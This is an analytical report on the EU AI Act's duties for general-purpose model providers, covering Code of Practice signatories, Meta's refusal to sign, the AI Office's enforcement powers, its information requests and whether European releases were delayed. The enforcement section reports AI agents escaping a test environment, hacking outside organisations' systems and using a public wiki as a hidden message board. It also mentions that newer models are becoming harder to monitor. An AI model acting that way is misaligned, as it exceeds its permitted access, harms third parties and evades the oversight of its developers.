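Calls for a delay have become quieter since enforcement began. Facebook Germany's entry of 31 August 2026 still lists a pause among its aims, but the papers it links to that aim date from March 2026 or earlier, so the company may not have removed it. No new formal proposal to postpone the model rules seems to have followed by early December 2026. Companies near 10^25 FLOP are now more likely to get relief from the threshold review than from a delay, since the Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole law.

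## Which companies signed the Code, and why Meta refused

Signatures on the Code are better evidence than lobbying letters of how companies expected the rules to affect them, because signing commits a company to specific work and a letter asking for a delay does not.

The signatures are still limited evidence of the compliance burden, because a provider has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs. Outsiders can infer from a signature which route looked better to the company, but not how much work either would take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects to need 60 person-months a year if it follows the Code and 75 if it proves compliance in its own way. It would sign, but it would also sign if the numbers were 600 and 750.

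### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of the Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. There seems to be no official list of upper-tier providers, so the grouping below is an estimate based on Epoch AI's list of developers with models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Amazon and Microsoft are not on that list, but both train their own large models.

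| Likely position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| In the upper tier | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, and xAI (one chapter) |
| Possibly in it | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Probably below it | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |

Signing the Safety and Security chapter probably added no work for the 15 companies in the last row, since the chapter is relevant only to upper-tier providers. So only about seven companies were really deciding whether to take on the most expensive part of the Code.

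On 4 August 2025 the European Commission listed 26 full signatories. Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined later, bringing the list to 28. It has since gained AI Studio Delta and lost eight small organisations: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Virtuo Turing and re-inventa (which seems to have replaced an earlier entry, Re-AuditIA).

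The eight probably left between February and September 2026. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) still counted 29 signatories on 3 February, which matches the list of 28 plus xAI. The Commission gives no reason for the departures. The eight seem more likely to have left because they did not provide general-purpose models and had no use for the Code than because they found the work too expensive. Every well-known developer that signed in 2025 was still on the list in September.

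Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI have signed the safety chapter. The other seven, Meta, NVIDIA, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Huawei and Aramco, have not signed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu have not signed either, so none of the large Chinese developers has.

Some of these companies may not offer an upper-tier model in the EU. But uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the EU market, so it is hard to argue that this applies to Chinese developers that release their weights openly. Of the companies that did not sign, only Meta's reasons are well known.

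### What a company gets for signing

The main benefit of signing is a known route to compliance. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories more predictable enforcement, focused on whether they keep to the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to work out which measures are adequate and then persuade the AI Office that they are.

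Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Kroet in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. A company with a yearly turnover of €150 billion could therefore be fined up to €4.5 billion.

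The staff time is small by comparison. The highest estimate in the tally for a large developer was 165 person-months per release. At The Future Society's assumed researcher salary of €424,906 a year, that is about €5.8 million. A 1% reduction in a €4.5 billion fine would save €45 million. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum, but legal exposure probably matters much more than staff time to a company of this size when it decides whether to sign.

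Signatories also belong to the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up on 2 February 2026. There they can learn how the Office interprets the Code before it examines their documents. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such a clause lets a company consider building a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. It also discussed what signatories must publish about their web crawlers.

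The drawback of signing is that vague duties become precise. For example, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. A signatory that reports on day 20 has clearly broken a commitment, but a company outside the Code could still argue that 20 days was reasonable.

### Why the others signed

**Mistral** was the first leading developer to commit to signing the Code, and OpenAI was the second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral does not seem to have published detailed reasons, though it had joined the call for a two-year pause only about a week earlier.

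**OpenAI** announced on 11 July 2025 that it would sign the Code, provided the member states' representatives approved the text. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company says signing reinforces measures it already had, such as its 2023 safety framework, its system cards and its use of outside testers. It asks for compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups, but does not complain about its own workload.

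OpenAI also had commercial reasons to sign. It says EU countries are among its top markets, and most of its announcement is about data centres, schools and partnerships with governments. A company that wants contracts from European governments has a reason to sign even if the Code is a nuisance.

A year later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which builds on the existing one and explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements, including the Code. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Two of the best-prepared developers therefore wrote new documents instead of adding to their old ones, which is some evidence of added drafting work, though not of how much.

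**Anthropic** gave similar reasons. It said the Frameworks required by the Code "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Its reservation was about flexibility, because it had revised that policy several times in nearly two years, for instance to clarify which attackers its security standard had to cover. It also warned that the industry was still developing best practices for assessing these risks. Anthropic seems to have worried more about rules locking in today's methods than about the amount of work.

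**Google** had the most reservations of the companies that signed in full. It warns in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the rules could hold back AI in Europe if they depart from EU copyright law, slow down approvals or force companies to reveal trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is understandable, because the AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports. The concern about approvals is less clear, since the Code does not require the Office's approval for a release. Google may have meant its own internal approvals, or feared that informal talks with the Office would become a form of permission.

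**Microsoft**'s president, Brad Smith, said only that the company would likely sign (Shah, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*).

**xAI** said it supported AI safety and would sign only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. The two chapters it rejected, documentation and copyright, require the least work. In the tally for a large developer, they take 1 to 4 of the 25 to 165 person-months, and the safety chapter accounts for nearly all the rest. If staff time had been xAI's main concern, it would have signed those two and rejected the safety chapter. It more likely objected to the legal risk of the copyright commitments.

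xAI is also a reminder that a signature does not prove that a company does the work. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison, almost a year after xAI signed, its framework still did not define who makes release decisions.

**Aleph Alpha**, a German developer much smaller than the others, signed all three chapters. It cited legal certainty and said it had tried during the drafting to keep the Code technically feasible and suited to small European companies. A ready-made list of tasks may be more useful to a small company because it has fewer lawyers to write its own.

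### What changed between the drafts

Companies had helped to soften the Code before they decided whether to sign it. Drafting began in July 2024, and nearly 1,400 participants took part in the first round, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a research note for the European Parliament. The first three drafts failed to satisfy the parties, and the final version got mixed reactions.

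Some demands shrank or disappeared along the way:

- **Specified risks:** the first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. Large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research were on that list but are not among the final four.
- **Data crawled by others:** the third draft, from March 2025, asked companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind outside datasets had obeyed robots.txt. The final Code has no such measure.
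- **Opt-out formats:** rightsholders wanted strict technical measures and thought robots.txt gave them too few options. The final Code names robots.txt and leaves other formats open.

The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version, but their content changed less than their number. The third draft's separate commitments on outside evaluators, protection for employees who raise concerns, and public transparency all became parts of other commitments.

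Each change is hard to trace to whoever asked for it, but those to the copyright chapter clearly favoured developers over rightsholders. Developers wanted more freedom over technical methods, as Marcelin and Apraxine explain, and rightsholders had not agreed on a replacement for robots.txt. A researcher cited in their note counted six alternatives, so requiring companies to support every format would have meant much more engineering. Dropping discrimination from the specified risks also saved developers a separate analysis, although they may still have to consider it among other possible risks.

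Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that model providers had won important concessions in the final draft, IAPP reported. Google supported this account when it said the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the early ones. The trade association CCIA still called the final text a disproportionate burden, but its members Amazon and Google signed it.

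The companies signed a softened version of the Code, and some might have refused the first draft. But the version they signed still included the most demanding safety work, including outside testing and full reports to the AI Office.

### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. His reasons were that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

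In the longer text published by TheFly, he also cited the July letter from European businesses and said he shared their concern that overreach would "throttle" the development of the most advanced models in Europe. The letter is weak support for his case because it predates the final Code, and two of the model developers behind it, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, have since signed the Code.

Kaplan did not estimate the cost or staff time, or name the measures he had in mind. Meta could easily afford the staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, so a few million euros of compliance work per model would not matter much to the company.

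The complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis. The Code relies on terms such as "state of the art", whose meaning changes over time, and following it does not prove that a company complies with the Act or with copyright law. A rightsholder might also try to use a company's copyright commitments against it in court. Even the European Commission saw a need for more clarity, since its October 2026 study was meant to determine how providers should interpret the Code's rules on risk responsibilities.

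Legal uncertainty is a better argument against the Act than against the Code, because a company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, which is vaguer. The company has to decide how much testing is enough with less guidance and no assurance that the AI Office will accept its answer.

### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Marcelin and Apraxine report that representatives of other large technology companies also thought, like Meta, that some measures exceeded the Act. But the Code is described in its own text as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones", as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. That is only the drafters' view, so comparing individual measures with the law is a fairer test.

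Part of the comparison depends on recital 114, a paragraph in the Act's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own.

| Measure in the Code | What the Act says | Does the Code go further? |
|---|---|---|
| Obey robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs | Article 53 requires a policy to identify and respect opt-outs, including through "state-of-the-art technologies" | No |
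| Give rightsholders a way to complain, and handle their complaints | Article 53 requires a copyright policy but does not mention complaints | Yes, modestly |
| Normally have outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk | Article 55 requires evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate | Yes |
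| Assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk | Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate the risks. Recital 114 gives accountability and governance processes as an example | Yes, in its detail |

External testing best supports Meta's claim that the Code goes beyond the Act. The Act seems to let a company choose between internal and external testing, while the Code requires external testing unless an exception applies.

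The Code's defenders could answer that the Act requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art, and that a company can hardly claim to meet that standard if only its own employees have tested the model. They could add that Article 56 says the Code must cover "at least" the Act's duties, which leaves room for more. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first depends on what the state of the art is, and the second implies that the Code may go beyond the Act.

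It is therefore fair to say that a few measures go beyond the Act's scope, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration. Each of the four has a recognisable basis in the Act, and none regulates an entirely new subject.

The Code is voluntary, but it may also affect companies that don't sign it. The AI Office needs some standard for judging whether their methods are adequate, and the Code is the obvious one. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that the Commission could also give the Code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, unless a qualified majority of the member states' experts rejected it. Meta seems to expect the Code to matter, since its German subsidiary was asking the German government for revisions to it two months after Meta refused to sign.

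### What Meta has done since

Meta still has all the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It must convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate instead of relying on the Code.

Meta moved closer to the Code's approach with its April 2026 safety framework. Most of this work would have been the same if it had signed. Not signing may even have created more work for Meta, because it has to explain why any method that differs from the Code's is good enough.

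Meta has released several models under its new Muse name in 2026. The first Muse Spark arrived in April without public weights. Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September, and Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model so far, on 12 October. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, and it had not announced a decision for Muse Wonder either.

Publishing the weights would very likely not reduce the documentation or safety work the Act requires of Meta, although Constantin presents that decision as the one that determines Meta's obligations. The open-source exemption can cover a smaller model but not one with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) had explained in September in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Muse Wonder is very likely in the systemic-risk tier, since Meta says it matches the leading models.

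The exemption could apply to the 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled and released openly. By a rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token), a model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 56 trillion tokens. If Meta used fewer tokens and the licence is open enough, it can skip the Model Documentation Form.

Meta does not seem to have changed its position on the Code. By 1 August 2026, however, it had signed the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). De Biase, an Italian journalist, takes this as a sign that Meta has come to see the European approach as sensible. A narrower explanation is that Meta objects to particular commitments and not to every EU code. The labelling code covers how people can recognise AI content, and signing it does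 not commit Meta to outside safety testing.

Meta was also cautious outside Europe. According to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, the White House was urging Meta in June 2026 to join a voluntary programme in which OpenAI, Google and others submitted their latest models for government review. This makes the cost of EU paperwork a less likely explanation for the refusal. Meta may have been slower than its competitors to accept outside review of its models.

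### What the signatures suggest about cost

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code, none of the well-known ones had left by September 2026, and even Google's list of concerns did not include the amount of testing. The most favourable interpretation is that the burden is bearable, which fits the earlier comparison with Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing practices, since both already did much of the work. But all the signatories would have had the same legal duties if they had refused, so their signatures are evidence that the Code did not look much worse than the alternative, and only weak evidence that the total burden is low.

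Signing the Code seems to have been less of a burden than staying out. That would explain why Mistral signed about a week after asking for a pause, and why Google signed while warning that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and still releases models, but a company's choice isn't entirely free when it expects more scrutiny and larger fines if it doesn't sign.

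xAI and Meta then look like companies that weighed the options differently. xAI judged the copyright commitments riskier than having no agreed route, and Meta made the same judgement about the whole Code. Neither company cited hours of work.

A more cynical theory is that large developers accept the rules because smaller rivals find them harder to follow. The theory has some merit, because the added work would take up a much larger share of staff time at a company of 50 people than at one of 2,000. A large developer could lose a little time and still gain if the rules slowed its competitors more.

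However, large companies would get that advantage without signing, because their rivals have to follow the Act either way. Meta would benefit from a barrier to entry as much as Google. The most expensive duties also apply only above 10^25 FLOP, which exempts most small companies. And OpenAI publicly asked for simpler rules for start-ups, although it gave up nothing by asking. The theory would be more convincing if large developers had opposed relief for smaller ones. Meta did oppose extending lighter penalties to mid-sized companies, but Meta refused to sign the Code.

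## What enforcement has demanded, and whether releases slowed

The record of what the AI Office asks of companies, as opposed to what they expected it to ask, begins in August 2026 and is still short. By early December the Commission had sent several sets of written questions, but it does not appear to have fined any model provider, ordered changes to a model or taken one off the market.

### The Commission's powers

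The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had four main powers over model providers since 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026; Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

| Article | Power | What it could cost a provider |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Staff and lawyers' time |
| 92 | Test a model, directly or through outside experts | Access to the model and technical support |
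| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Engineering work, or lost sales in the EU |
| 101 | Impose fines | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum is €15 million however small the company is, so a provider with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its annual turnover. Nothing so far suggests that the Commission would fine a small company close to the maximum.

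According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can test a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or when its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission's implementing rules, published on EUR-Lex, require the Office to specify which components it wants and how the provider should give access, which should spare providers some guesswork.

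Before the Commission orders changes under Article 93, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Cornelißen points out that a company can be fined for a misleading answer or for refusing access, even if its model otherwise complies with the rules.

Most supervision is less formal than this. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it will use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. The dialogues must take up some of the companies' time, and at the best-known developers they probably take more than the formal requests do, but nobody publishes how many meetings are held or who prepares for them.

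### How many people do the enforcing

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports the staff numbers in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. Stan (2026) gives a lower figure for the unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, perhaps because she counted at a different time or left out some posts.

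The AI Office has about three people for each upper-tier provider, if there are about a dozen such providers. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks to study a single question at Anthropic, so the AI Office can't look into every risk at every company in that depth. It can get help from the Scientific Panel and from specialised AI safety firms, and it has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser. But public authorities compete with companies for the same experts (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*).

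The Office's small enforcement team can't ask many detailed questions at once, which limits the work it creates for companies. But it may also take longer to settle what counts as enough testing, and companies have to guess until it does.

The Office will probably learn of more problems from outside reports than it could find by itself. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers at model providers and a channel for downstream companies to report a provider. A complaint from a customer who never received the model's documentation could lead to a formal request.

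### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler, the lawyer whose firm represents providers. This fits what Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview published that Wednesday, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time "this week". Some reports give the end of August or early September, but they seem to describe the same requests.

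More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, a Commission spokesman said, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports. The requests had two parts. One dealt with copyright and transparency, and went largely to companies without a published training summary. The other dealt with safety and security. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

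- how developers protect their models, including the physical infrastructure, against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Mätzler adds that providers of upper-tier models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission has not published how many companies received them.

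It is less clear whether the largest laboratories were among the recipients. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. According to Cornelißen's summary of an Agence Europe report, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier similarly told the news agency that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by mid-September it had not said whether either had received a formal request. Most likely, both were left out in August and received their first formal requests in October.

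If so, informal cooperation seems to bring some relief from formal questions, as the Commission had promised signatories of the Code. But for OpenAI and Anthropic, the relief lasted less than two months and ended because of specific incidents.

### What it takes to answer

The Office titled its letter "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes that it was not that simple. His firm, Prighter, benefits if companies think they need help, though it also handles real requests, which few other commentators do. He gives no public figure for the hours involved.

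Judging by the questions, the work varies a lot between companies. A signatory with a current Framework and Model Report has already described its security measures, outside evaluators and monitoring, so it would mostly need to find the right passages and update them. A company without those documents would have to write the explanations from scratch, and might discover while doing so that it lacks a policy it needs. For a company that had never published its training summary, much of the work was overdue.

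In an invented example, answering a request with 40 questions at four hours each would take 160 hours, or one person-month. If lawyers and executives spent another 160 hours checking the answers, the total would be two person-months. One such request every quarter would take eight person-months a year, which is 0.03% of the staff time at a company of 2,000 people and 1.3% at a company of 50. This time would be in addition to the earlier tallies, which did not include formal requests. Answering questions is therefore unlikely to take much of a big developer's staff time unless the requests become much longer or more frequent.

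The Commission does not seem to have published the August deadline, which *Article 91* required it to set. OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the October requests by 4 December, so neither took more than about nine weeks.

The legal risk probably adds more work than the number of questions does. Each request must warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the company remains responsible even if its lawyers supply the answer. An engineer could explain in an email how the company protects its model weights, but because of the possible fine, the company will want several people to check that the explanation is accurate and leaves out nothing important.

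A company that doesn't answer a request from the Commission can also be fined, though accounts of the procedure differ. Euractiv says the Commission first sends a second request, then can fine the company if it still doesn't reply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says that refusing a request can itself lead to a fine.

### OpenAI's incident reports

The first serious incidents came just before the enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

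The timing of a later incident report is in dispute. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the Graz DseWiki, an Austrian wiki, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed a report about it, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly, according to The Next Web.

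The Code, which OpenAI has signed, allows at most 15 days for a first report. If the incident was serious enough to require a report, and OpenAI's leadership knew about it for several weeks but reported it only in September, the company probably missed the deadline. But OpenAI may have reported it to the Commission in August without announcing it. It is also debatable whether agents leaving messages on a wiki caused the kind of harm the reporting duty covers. Outsiders would need to see the report and its filing date to settle these questions.

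Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that a company has to be precise about the measures it plans to take. The company therefore has to find out what its agents did, choose a remedy and describe it accurately, which takes more than a short notice. A responsible company would do most of this work after any such incident, so the added burden is mainly the report itself and the pressure to finish it quickly.

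These incidents also changed the Commission's tone. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, but it did not start a recall. On the same day researchers published an account of an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages.

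### Testing by the EU's cybersecurity agency

By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

The access took months to arrange. By May 2026 OpenAI had offered it, but talks with Anthropic were still at an early stage, KFGO reported. Anthropic later offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. At first the EU had not decided who would do the testing. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* lists ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as candidates.

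The arrangements seem to have begun voluntarily, since this was before August and the Commission could not yet demand access. Nothing indicates that ENISA's tests are a formal evaluation under Article 92. The companies probably have to set up accounts, answer technical questions and handle confidential findings, much as they would for any other outside evaluator. Judging by METR's reviews, that could take from less than one person-month to several. Companies don't have to delay a release for ENISA, because the law doesn't require its approval.

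Still, a company that already works with outside evaluators may now have to support one more, and the tests may overlap. For example, several evaluators could each test whether the same model can break into the same kind of network. Companies could save some of this effort if the AI Office accepted results from ENISA or a qualified private evaluator.

### The October requests and possible investigations

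On 14 October Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Office had found the documents the two companies had already volunteered insufficient.

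Existing practice seems to reduce the burden only partly. Even these two well-prepared developers could not answer the regulator's questions about a particular incident from their voluntary documents.

By November the Commission's questions had become more specific. It asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions may have come from a second round of requests, or the report may have described the October requests more fully.

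The question about monitoring could take the most work because it concerns an open research problem. A company can count incidents from its own records, but it may need to run new experiments to explain how well it can still monitor a new model.

Formal proceedings may follow. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A formal investigation could last for months and would probably take far more of lawyers' time than a request.

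Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The argument against coverage is that the Act exempts research, and the models were in testing when they broke out. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support that argument because they treat a model's life as beginning with its large training run, long before release.

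Whether the duties extend to internal testing could change the compliance burden more than anything else in the enforcement record so far. If they apply only to models on the market, a company can concentrate its EU compliance work on the weeks around a release. If they also cover internal testing, it may have to secure its test environments, monitor its agents inside them and document both to the AI Office's satisfaction. Careful developers would want secure test environments anyway, but they would no longer choose how much to spend on them or when.

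### Pressure for more enforcement, and for less

The Future Society and other organisations want the Commission to go much further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they asked EU leaders to use every stage of enforcement, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Such checks would add work for companies, which would have to keep evidence that others can verify. They would also make it harder for a company to save money by doing less than it reports.

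Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. She said it should also ask whether companies have adequately considered fundamental rights and risks to society. Companies have less experience testing in these areas, so questions about them could create more new work than further questions about cybersecurity.

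Political pressure from the United States discourages enforcement. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as he says it did with the EU's digital markets rules. The Commission may therefore prefer dialogue to orders even where it has a good legal case. A mild enforcement record would then reflect diplomacy more than companies' compliance.

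### Whether European releases came later

Companies often warn that regulation will delay new technology in Europe. Bertuzzi wrote in August 2026 that some of the most advanced models might launch in the EU "a few weeks later" than elsewhere while companies completed their compliance work. Comparing release dates in the EU and elsewhere would test that forecast.

The table lists some well-known cases, with dates from company announcements and news coverage at the time. It is not a complete list of releases.

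| Model or product | United States | EU | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy: Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No clear public reason |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; the dispute was mainly about privacy law |
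| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition law: the Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | August 2025 | No noticeable gap |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | No noticeable gap |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | November 2025 | No noticeable gap |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | December 2025 | No noticeable gap |

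The long gaps all opened before the duties for general-purpose models began, so compliance with those duties can't have caused them. Expectations about the Act may have played some part in Meta's decision, but privacy law was the more immediate problem. Apple's case involved competition law and phone features rather than a new frontier model, though people often cite it as proof that "EU regulation" delays AI.

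The four models released after the duties began came out in Europe and the United States at about the same time, which is mild evidence against a delay of several weeks. The companies had also spent two years setting up European subsidiaries and dealing with privacy regulators, so the timing doesn't show that the Act caused the improvement.

American rules interrupted access to models at least once. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Cornelißen cites the block as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable. Bertuzzi describes a Mythos-based model that Anthropic pulled under US export controls because of concerns about its cyber capabilities. Someone who looked only at availability in Europe could mistake this loss of access for an effect of the AI Act.

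### Did the documents come late instead?

Companies could also keep to their release schedule by finishing the paperwork afterwards. There are signs that this happened in the first year.

OpenAI's public training summary for GPT-5.2 was due at release but is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months later and three days before the Commission could issue fines. The document might have replaced an earlier version, or OpenAI might count GPT-5.2 as a later version of an older model, which would extend the deadline to August 2027. But an AI Office official had already said in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary, while some smaller ones were forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

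The lack of delay in late 2025 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. A company that could release a model first and publish the summary later, without risking a fine, had no reason to delay the release. It might behave differently now. The evidence would be more convincing if there were also no delay for flagship models released after August 2026, but the table has no matching dates for those.

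The March remark also goes against the usual assumption about company size. Some small companies cooperated sooner, even though they have fewer people to spare for compliance. They may have had simpler data to describe, or less to fear from rightsholders who read the summary. Reluctance to disclose seems to have held back the largest developers more than a shortage of staff did.

### Delays that release dates cannot show

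Comparing release dates in the United States and the EU misses any delay that affects both. Large developers usually prefer one worldwide launch, because a staggered one annoys customers and complicates marketing. If a company spends two extra weeks finishing its Model Report and then releases the model everywhere on the same day, the comparison shows no delay, even though every user waited two weeks longer.

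To detect a delay caused by the Act, one would need to know when each model was technically ready and what the company did between then and the release. Only the company has those records, and even they might be hard to interpret, because several things can hold up a launch at once. If safety testing, a chip shortage and a late product change each hold up a release until the same week, removing the EU paperwork would not make the release any earlier.

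Comparing release dates also leaves out models that never reach Europe. A small developer in Asia or the United States might decide that the EU market is not worth an authorised representative, a training summary and a copyright policy, and might not announce that decision. The Commission also declined to comment in September on which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

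The United Kingdom could serve as a partial comparison because its privacy law is close to the EU's, but it has no equivalent of the Act's model duties. If new models regularly reached Britain and the United States together and the EU several weeks later, the AI Act would become a more likely cause of the delay than privacy law. But a gap between Britain and the EU can have other causes. Bard and the Claude chatbot both launched in Britain well before they reached the EU, and this was years before the model duties applied.

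A useful study would record the launch dates of every upper-tier model in all three markets, separately from those of products built on the models, and ask each company why any dates differ. With a dozen or so providers and perhaps a few dozen releases a year, the AI Office or a university group could manage this. The sample would still be small, so one company's decision to postpone a few launches could change the average.
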